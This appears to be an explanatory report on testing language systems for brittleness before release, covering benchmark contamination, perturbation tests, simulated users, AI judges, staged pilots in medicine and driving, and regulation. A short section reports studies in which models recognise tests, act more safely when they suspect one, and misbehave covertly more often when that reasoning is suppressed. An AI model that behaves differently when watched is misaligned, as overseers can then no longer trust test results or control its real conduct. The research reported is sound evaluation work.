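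In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was seldom just searching for an exception to a rule.

OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems both used a favourite technique from the work of mathematician Roman Sauer, according to Sauer's account in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The model had reused a published pattern to solve something new. Sauer adds that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks that they apply again and again. Reusing patterns is therefore compatible with understanding, and the claim that language models can only repeat their training data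 is false.

The proofs are much weaker evidence that a chatbot will handle an incomplete patient history well. A mathematical problem states everything the solver needs, while a patient may not mention that a headache began suddenly. Mathematicians can also check a proof before they rely on it, and Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the OpenAI results came with a complete computer-checked proof. Failures do little harm in this setting. The model produced no result on about nine in ten of the problems, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, but the project was still a historic success. A triage system with that record would be unusable, because the patient cannot check the advice and may act on the first answer.

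### Newer models, and people under the same changes

Newer models are much less likely to fail when only the form of a problem changes. The best models can now handle altered alphabets and reworded patient complaints. Models have improved more slowly on problems where the change removes the answer they would normally give. GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model, still often picked an answer when no option was right.

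A model's size and settings can matter as much as its age. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed instructions about the cost of errors even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini hardly responded to these instructions without reasoning but followed them closely when it used reasoning. A company that saves money by choosing a smaller model or less reasoning may therefore end up with a weakness that the best models have largely lost.

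Some of these changes also cause people to make mistakes. People's accuracy stayed level on the altered alphabets but fell considerably on damaged driving images, and wrong suggestions from a computer misled even very experienced radiologists. Merenda and colleagues included a benchmark for the Einstellung effect, which is the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits. Psychologists first described this effect in people, although physicians did better than models on the benchmark. Most of the medical tests that altered a question had no human comparison, so they don't show whether a competent person would have coped with the change.

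### Does a deployer need to settle the question?

For most decisions about a language system, a hospital or bank needs to know how often the system fails on the cases it handles there, and why, rather than whether it understands. The remedy depends on the cause. If a triage system misses emergencies because its instructions don't specify how bad a missed emergency is, the hospital can change the instructions. If the system lacks facts, it needs to ask more questions. If it still gives dangerous advice with complete information, clear priorities and freedom to answer in its own words, the hospital should not use it for triage, whether or not it understands.

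The question matters more for situations that nobody has tested, such as a rare disease or a strange obstacle on the road. A deployer has to predict what the system will do in those situations, so evidence that it has learned the right general rule would be valuable. Current evidence from inside models is a poor basis for that prediction. Gemma 4B's internal activity separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in the researchers' test, yet the model chose the wrong answer letter 45% of the time.

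## Which tests can expose brittleness before release?

A hospital, bank or carmaker can test a system for brittleness before anyone relies on it by running it on stored or invented cases. Engineers call this *offline* testing. Each method misses some weaknesses, so a careful evaluator uses several. The order matters because even a well-run test is useless if it tests the wrong task.

### Stating the task

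The evaluator first writes down what the system will do, who will use it and which errors are unacceptable. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAFE-Triage, a framework for testing tools that advise patients how urgently they need care, and applied it to two such tools for people outside hospital. In one, GPT-5.2 handled the whole task, while in the other a statistical model chose the urgency level from answers to yes-or-no questions and a language model wrote the text.

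Stating the purpose makes a gap in the researchers' data easy to see. They measured accuracy on 10,030 hospital records, but the hospital had admitted all of those patients, and only 43 were at the two least urgent of the five levels. The records can show whether a tool separates very urgent cases from moderately urgent ones but not, as the researchers acknowledge, whether it recognises people who could safely stay at home.

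A written statement of the task exposes mismatches like this one, but it reveals nothing about the system itself. It can also leave out a group of users or a kind of error that nobody thought of.

### Does the score measure the task?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Suppose a benchmark reuses a maths exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how well a model will calculate with harder ones.

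That example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and recorded how their makers had designed and justified them.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
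| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, most of these papers did not report whether the gap between two models could be due to chance, which matters to anyone choosing a system by its benchmark score.

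Faulty scoring can also produce misleading results from good questions. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems. The same model's score rose from 71% to 93% when they gave it room to finish its answers and accepted a second way of indicating the final number. Checking construct validity can expose a misleading score, but the evaluator still has to run a better test to find out how well the system performs.

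### Has the model seen the questions?

Evaluators seldom have access to a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used three methods to look for it in MMLU, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found substantially overlapping wording and the right answer for 13.8%. A model could have seen those questions in training, but the search can't confirm that it did.

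The researchers then hid a word or a wrong option in each question and asked six models to restore it. On average, this method flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. That figure is probably much too high, because they compared the models with random guessing, and a language model can often fill a gap in a sentence it has never seen. Testing the models on new questions as well would have provided a fairer comparison.

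Their third method was a paraphrase audit of 100 other questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, first in different words and then with its key people or things described instead of named.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Described indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
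| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Reddy M and Karmakar took the average drop of 7 points as evidence that part of the score comes from familiar wording, but their audit has several problems. GPT-4o did better on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although it got 92.6% of the original medical questions right in the study by Bedi and colleagues. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a scoring fault like the one that affected Qwen2.5-7B seems more likely. The paper's results by subject also imply an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7. The large drops for Qwen3 and Llama deserve attention, but they could also arise because the indirect versions require the extra step of working out what the question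 describes.

Opoku and Banahene deal with that last problem by writing unpublished control questions and rewording them in the same way. A model cannot have memorized the originals, so a drop in accuracy shows how much harder the rewording makes a question.

They also measured how much contamination a paraphrase audit misses. They trained four small models on 100 maths questions from a benchmark, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 100 others left out of training. Accuracy rose by 25 points more on the leaked questions than on the others when the original wording was used, and by 19 points more when the leaked questions were paraphrased in ways the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings would detect only the 6-point difference. For one of the four models, accuracy rose more on the paraphrases than on the originals, so the audit would have found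 no sign of the leak.

The hidden share of the gain, about 76%, is uncertain (95% interval 50% to 113%) and could differ in large commercial models. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a paraphrase audit even when much of its score comes from having seen the questions. Questions written after the model's training ended are safer. For market forecasts, where new questions take time to resolve, the recall test by Gao and colleagues is a partial substitute.

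### Altering and removing inputs

Perturbation tests can also show whether an answer depends on the right features of a case. *perturber* (2026) is a service that alters text through changes such as simpler language, translation into another language and back, and negation. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on MMLU and found that synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while changes to sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. On open-ended clinical questions, synonyms lowered scores by only 1.25 points out of 50.

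An evaluator should include some changes that ought to alter the answer. A triage system that sends everyone to hospital would pass every rewording test because its advice never changes, but it would fail a test that removes the alarming symptom. Evaluators can similarly remove the scan from a medical question or the camera images from a driving task.

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept benchmark questions word for word but placed them in longer conversations. In some conversations, a simulated user revealed personal details, such as their first language or lack of health insurance. Others contained a "bait", such as a wrong answer proposed by the user or the question "Are you sure?"

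They report two measures for nine models. The *degradation rate* is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, and the *flip rate* is the share of all answers that change between right and wrong in either direction. On health questions, the most damaging bait was loosely related information, with a degradation rate of 27.2%. Flip rates were even higher. Answers to those questions were graded with a score, and the researchers counted a change only if the score moved by more than 0.3, so some changes may reflect inconsistent grading.

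### Forty changes behind a ten-point drop

To test for brittleness, a hospital could give a triage system 200 patient messages, then give it the same messages reworded without changing the facts.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right as written | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Wrong as written | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, a net loss of 20 cases, but the system's result changes in 40 cases. Thirty go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, and the average reflects only the difference. If 20 cases had gone each way, accuracy would have stayed at 85% and the hospital would have seen no problem in the average.

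Only 140 messages, or 70%, got the right advice both times. That figure is lower than either accuracy score and more useful to a hospital that cannot control how patients phrase their messages. The degradation rate is 30 out of 170, or 17.6%, and the flip rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

McNemar's test shows whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If *b* is the number of cases that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right, the statistic is

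(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² ÷ 40 = 10.

If rewording made the messages no harder overall, each changed case would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A statistic above 3.84 would then occur about 5% of the time, and one of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rewording lowered accuracy. The formula leaves out the 160 unchanged cases because they don't favour either wording.

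*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.0 here. An exact coin-toss calculation is better when few cases change, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses one to compare models of Yiddish.

The test measures only whether the changes are lopsided, so 20 changes each way would give a statistic of zero despite 40 changes in total. It also treats every case as independent. If the 200 messages were 20 versions of each of ten patients' stories, the result would look far more certain than it was. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests models on altered French text, handles this by resampling whole groups of related questions instead of single ones.

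### Running the same case again

Some of the 40 changes might have happened without any rewording, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. The hospital should therefore run the original messages twice. If 24 results changed between those two runs, it could attribute only 16 of the 40 changes to the rewording.

Repeating a test also reveals occasional errors. If a system gives dangerous advice on a case 5% of the time, a single run will usually miss the error, but 20 runs have a 64% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

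Running the same case repeatedly can expose inconsistent answers, but not an error that a system makes every time. Heerschap and colleagues ran each of 40 vignettes 20 times. The tool with the statistical model gave each vignette the same level of urgency in all 20 runs, while the GPT-5.2 tool chose its most common level in an average of 85% of runs. On the hospital records, however, the statistical tool chose the recorded level 42.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the GPT-5.2 tool.

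### Confidence and the ability to defer

If a system states how confident it is, the evaluator can group its answers by confidence and compare each group's stated confidence with its accuracy. A system that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 75 of them right is overconfident by 15 points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The evaluator can calculate this error before and after an alteration, as *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* does, to see whether confidence falls when accuracy does.

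Good calibration is not enough. A system that gets 80% of cases right and always states 80% confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence scores don't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Evaluators also need to test whether the system *defers*, which means passing a case to a person or asking for missing information instead of answering.

An evaluator can test whether a system defers when it should by mixing ordinary cases with ones that lack an essential fact or have no correct option. The results should include both the errors that deferring prevented and the ordinary cases the system deferred unnecessarily, because a system that defers every case makes no mistakes but saves nobody any work. The test provides little evidence about whether the person who receives a deferred case will handle it well.

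### Simulated users

A conversation can reveal whether a system asks for a missing fact or forgets one the user has already given. Recruiting people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second language model to simulate the user.

Simulated users tend to make the task too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to an assistant based on GPT-5.2. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and often gave all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

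Testing with simulated users can overstate or understate an assistant's performance. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers made assistants look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to medicine, but the triage study had a related problem. When the tool with the statistical model asked about a symptom that the notes did not mention, the simulated patient answered "no". Of the answers to that tool, 78% were "no", and nobody could tell how many of those symptoms were absent. The simulated patient talking to the GPT-5.2 tool could say that it did not know, but expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies. Real patients are often unsure,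 so this test could not show how either tool handles uncertain answers.

Checking the simulator is difficult too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulator designed to give one assistant kinder feedback. None of the four sets of checks detected the bias, although it changed the assistants' ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should not rely on the simulated results.

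### Scoring errors by severity

In an accuracy score, a needless trip to hospital and a missed heart attack count equally. Heerschap and colleagues therefore separated errors by direction and size, using the urgency level a nurse had recorded for each patient.

| | GPT-5.2 tool | Tool with statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Not urgent enough | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Too urgent | 29.5% | 27.4% |
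| *Most urgent patients only:* not urgent enough | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| *Most urgent patients only:* wrong by two or more levels | 1.9% | 45.1% |

The GPT-5.2 tool under-triaged 13.1% of patients overall, but 67.1% of those who most needed immediate care. Almost all of those errors were off by one level, while the other tool was often off by two or more. Some disagreements with the nurses may not be errors, because only the nurses could see the patients and measure their vital signs.

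The researchers also added cases of illnesses that a triage tool must not miss. Each tool usually chose the right level of urgency in only one of four cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to show developers a problem to investigate.

Scoring errors by severity cannot reveal a harm that none of the test cases could produce. If the evaluator combines the errors into one number, as Wu and colleagues did with their weights for mild and severe harm, the result also depends on a judgment of how much worse one error is than another. A test like this has far too few cases to show that a harm is rare.

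### When an alteration changes the answer

All these methods assume that the evaluator knows the right answer to the altered case. In one question, Kostić and colleagues changed "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate over that option too, so a model's mistake on the question would be weak evidence of brittleness.

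Such changes can be common when language models do the rewriting. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models. The original meaning was kept in 96% of paraphrases from GPT-OSS 20B, 78% from Qwen3 4B and 62% from Gemma 3 27B. At those rates, between 8 and 76 of the hospital's 200 reworded messages would have changed in meaning, and 76 is nearly twice the number of results that changed.

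Automated checks of whether altered test items keep their meaning give mixed results. GPT-5.4 found no serious change of meaning in 196 pairs of texts for *AgentRobustBench* (2026). In *StabilityBench*, GPT-4o-mini confirmed that the task was unchanged for every health question but for only 35% of the items in a safety benchmark, partly because it refused harmful requests. A better check is to have experts answer both versions without seeing the answer key, which also shows whether the new version is harder for people.

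### When AI judges disagree

Evaluators often use another language model to grade long answers. In the triage study, grades from a GPT-5.2 judge had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with clinicians' grades, yet both sets of grades favored the same tool overall. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to compare two systems but too unreliable to grade individual answers.

Judges also disagree with each other. On one set of diagnostic cases in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. On other tasks, Claude was the best judge. Results can be much better. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between judges' and physicians' scores on one set of clinical notes.

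Adding more AI judges does not necessarily help. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared how four AI judges and clinicians graded 50 answers for appropriate uncertainty. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and pooling their grades did not improve on the best single judge. Small changes to a judge's instructions can also change how strictly it grades, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), so a judge can be brittle in much the same way as the system it grades.

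In the triage study, giving the judge an expert's answer raised its correlation with clinicians from 0.31 to 0.73 on whether the recommended care was appropriate, but made little difference for qualities such as brevity. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for every quality it grades.

### When a model recognises the test

Test results may not carry over to real use if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and newer models from each company did better than older ones. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, it may not act differently.

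There is some evidence that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. In the simulated robot tasks of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it did not. But the more obvious hazards may also have looked more like tests, which would produce the same difference even if suspecting a test had no effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a stronger experiment, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and found that it misbehaved covertly more often.

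These studies measured safe behaviour, not medical or financial accuracy, so it is uncertain how much they matter for brittleness tests. The greater risk may be that a system is more cautious in tests than in use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing with real messages, with personal details removed, instead of tidy exam questions.

### When developers train on the test

Once a test is public, developers can tune their models to it, even without cheating, by keeping the methods that raise the score. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some questions for later use. Evaluators can also write new cases for each release.

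A developer may make a triage model less brittle by training it on altered questions, such as thousands of ways to describe chest pain. To test whether this worked, the evaluator has to use kinds of alteration that the developer did not train on. New examples of a familiar kind would show only that the model had learned to handle that kind.

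## What evidence from real use is enough to deploy?

Good results in offline tests are a reason to try a system on real cases, but not to release it. *Deployment readiness* means adequate evidence that a system is safe and useful for a stated task, group of users and setting. Some of that evidence can only come from real use, and collecting it is risky because the system may affect people before anyone knows how safe it is. Developers can limit the risk by increasing the system's influence in stages.

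### From silent running to limited release

| Stage | What to measure | Who can stop the system | What would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How often the outputs match what turned out to be right, and how often they would have been dangerous | The organisation running it | Few dangerous outputs on the kinds of case it will handle |
| Supervised pilot | Every intervention, and what users do with the answers | A supervisor, in the middle of a case | Few interventions, including in difficult cases |
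| Randomized trial | Outcomes with and without the system | An independent committee that sees the interim results | Better outcomes, or equally good ones at lower cost |
| Limited release | Rare harms, complaints and changes over time | The organisation, the developer or a regulator | For wider release, a low rate of harm at a review date fixed in advance |

During *silent running*, a system processes live cases, but nobody uses its outputs to make decisions. A bank can run a system on this month's loan applications while staff decide as usual, and a carmaker can record the path a model would have chosen while a person drives. This tests the system on real, untidy inputs at little risk. But the bank won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the carmaker can't observe what would have happened if the car had taken the model's path. A chatbot that talks with patients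 can't be tested this way, because its questions affect what they say next.

In a supervised pilot, the outputs reach people, but a qualified person watches and can step in, as test drivers do in driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) explains that developers analyse each intervention to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. The number of interventions depends partly on how cautious the supervisor is, so a low number is weak evidence unless the supervisors had clear instructions.

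A randomized trial can show whether people are better off with the system, but the result may change as users get used to the system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects. The *immediate* effect is the change when someone first uses a tool, and the *habituation* effect is the further change after repeated use. Together they make up the *global* effect, which compares constant use with no use. The *skilling* effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

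A tool might prevent four errors per 100 patients when doctors first use it, but if they then check its advice less carefully and make three more errors, the net benefit is only one error prevented. A trial that ended after a week would greatly overstate the benefit. If the same doctors made two more errors per 100 patients when the tool broke down than they did before they had it, using the tool would also have harmed their skills. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of decision tools and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with such changes. They propose trials in which some users start using the tool and others stop at different times, alongside groups who always or never have it. Their method assumes that the tool gives a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial, so it doesn't fit most language systems exactly. However, the same changes in behaviour can occur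 with those systems.

In a limited release, an organisation restricts a system to certain places, users or tasks while looking for harms too rare to appear in a trial. It needs a way to find those harms, such as phoning patients two weeks later, because people who received bad advice may never report it.

Some products can skip a stage of testing. A hospital doesn't need a randomized trial for a tool that drafts appointment letters if staff read each letter and can easily spot mistakes. The case for a trial is much stronger when the user can't check the answer.

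### How few trials there are in medicine

Sivanathan and colleagues cite two reviews to show how little of the medical evidence comes from real care. The first, by Bedi and others, covered 519 evaluations of language models published up to early 2024, and only 5% (about 26) used data from real patient care.

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies, about one in 243, were prospective randomized trials with real patient data. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples of fewer than 30.

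A much larger share of studies used real patient data in the second review (23%) than in the first. Researchers may have started using more real data, but the reviews may also have defined it differently. The second review relied on language models to sort the studies, so its counts could contain errors. Neither problem is likely to change the conclusion that randomized trials were very rare.

More trials are coming. For *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026), Woolley, Collins and colleagues searched the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in April 2026 and found 5,828 records that mentioned AI, including 3,019 studies that tested an intervention. But the search covered every kind of AI, and an automated check classified 958 of the records as not involving AI.

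Many trials are also too small to detect rare harm. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* reviewed a separate set of 19 trials, eight of which used language models. The median trial had 335 participants. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on clinicians working with language models preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend running trials at several centres, in ordinary clinical work, and giving priority to measuring safety and errors.

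### How patient selection can flatter a pilot

Google's AMIE is a language system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Its pilot in a Boston primary care clinic is a good example of how to supervise such a system, but it also shows how little even a careful pilot can prove. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the pilot, which ran between April and November 2025. Patients had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses, and the clinician they later saw received the transcript and a summary.

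A physician watched every conversation live and had to stop it in any of four circumstances:

- there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- the conversation was causing the patient significant distress
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop.

The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data. AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers recorded but did not show to patients or clinicians. The study therefore combined a supervised pilot of AMIE's conversations with silent running of its plans.

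No physician had to stop AMIE in the 100 completed conversations. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Reviewers who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

Despite the zero, the supervising physicians gave help that an unsupervised patient would not have had. In one case they asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, in another they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in a third they had to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

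The comparison with clinicians was also not fully independent, because they could read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient. Clinicians reported having no chance to read them beforehand in only 16 of the 60 surveys returned. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis used to score AMIE.

The choice of patients matters most. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a conversation. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients did not need emergency care. Each had a single main complaint, had English listed as their primary language and used a computer, not a phone. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

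Suppose that 2% of a clinic's patients have an emergency and that a system gives dangerous advice to half of them. The risk is 1% per patient, so the chance of seeing no dangerous advice in a pilot with 100 patients is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If staff first remove 19 out of every 20 emergencies, the chance rises to about 95%, even though the system is just as dangerous in an emergency.

Sivanathan and colleagues call the AMIE study a responsible design but the "exact inverse" of unsupervised triage. Excluding likely emergencies was the right choice for a first pilot, but it means the results are not evidence that AMIE can decide who needs emergency care. The results do support a second supervised pilot with a wider range of patients, or the use of AMIE for similar patients who will soon see a clinician. Screening can also fail, as it did for two patients who turned out during the conversation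 to have concerns about pregnancy or mental health, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit.

Selection can also happen after the system has answered. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an AI primary care service in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only cases in which the AI's confidence exceeded a set threshold. Below the threshold, the diagnoses matched in 87.0% of cases. This filter is reasonable if the released product also passes low-confidence cases to a clinician. But the study had already excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis, and the product would need to recognise those patients and pass them on too.

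### What zero failures can prove

If each case has an independent probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 cases without harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3%. To show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 is seriously harmed, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases in a row without serious harm.

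Testing the dangerous cases directly can often provide enough evidence sooner. If a triage system handles 300 emergencies without missing one, it probably misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. If 1% of its future patients are emergencies, that rate means fewer than one missed emergency per 10,000 patients. Running the system silently in an emergency department, without letting its output affect care, could supply 300 emergencies fairly quickly. Those emergencies would have to resemble the ones in later use, and this method cannot detect harm to the other 99% of patients.

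Fatal crashes are rare, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a very safe fleet may have a fatal crash in that time. Engineers can allow for one or two deaths by requiring more miles, as long as they fix the distance in advance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that the usual bell-curve approximation is inaccurate for so few events. The table uses exact Poisson probabilities, which suit counts of rare events, to show how often two imaginary fleets would pass.

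| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing if the fleet has 80% fewer deaths than human drivers | Chance of passing if it has 20% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% | 9% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% | 11% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% | 12% |

A few hundred million miles of driving can be enough to detect a large improvement but not a modest one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, and 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement.

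Critics have questioned both the assumptions and the calculation. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion for safety engineers, includes an objection to the assumed fleet size of 100 cars. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for that fleet, but 100,000 cars each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. That is correct, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a large deployment, so the evidence would arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform.

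Driverless Future, a commentary site, objects that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths instead of fatal crashes. Deaths are not independent events, because one crash can kill several people. The site's figures for deaths and fatal crashes would raise the 275 million miles only to about 300 million. Dependence can matter more in medicine, where 1,000 cases from one clinic may involve the same few doctors and similar patients.

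Less serious events provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Human drivers had 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car at least matches the human rate. But a car could avoid most minor collisions and still handle a rare, deadly situation badly.

Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are close to the distance in the first row of the table. They would meet that standard only if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, the national death rate were a fair comparison for the roads those cars use, and the software had stayed the same throughout.

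### After a software update

The bound of 3/*n* applies to the version that handled the *n* cases. If an update changes the system's behavior, the old cases are weaker evidence about the new version. After 50 conversations in the AMIE pilot, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the servers had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. But if the two models are treated as different systems, each has only about 50 conversations and an upper bound of about 6% instead of 3%.

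After a small change, a developer can reuse earlier evidence by replaying stored cases through the new version and counting how many outputs change in a way that matters. If the old version's rate of harm is at most *h* and a share *c* of the outputs change, the new version's rate is at most *h* + *c*, because in the worst case every changed output is harmful. After 30,000 cases without harm, *h* is about 0.01%. If the update changes 1% of the outputs, the bound rises about 100-fold, to 1.01%. Experts can lower it by reviewing the 300 changed answers, which is much less work than finding 30,000 new patients.

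Replaying cases works well for single answers, such as a summary of a bank document, but less well for conversations and driving, where a different question or manoeuvre changes what follows. An update can introduce a fault into a system with a long record, as happened when a software release made some Waymo cars set off too early near school buses.

### What regulators require

No authority described here requires the full sequence of stages for every language system. Whether a product needs independent approval before sale often depends on what the developer says it is for.

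The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer must evaluate the clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after sale, and an independent body checks all but the lowest-risk devices. The evidence does not have to include a randomized trial. US law also defines medical devices by intended use, but it excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

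A general chatbot may fall outside both regimes if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people use it that way. OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is for neither purpose therefore matters legally as well as medically, although regulators can also consider how a company promotes a product. The EU rules may become lighter, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify them and change how the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices.

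US bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate their models, which means having people who did not build a model check its design, data and results. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the guidance in place since 2011.

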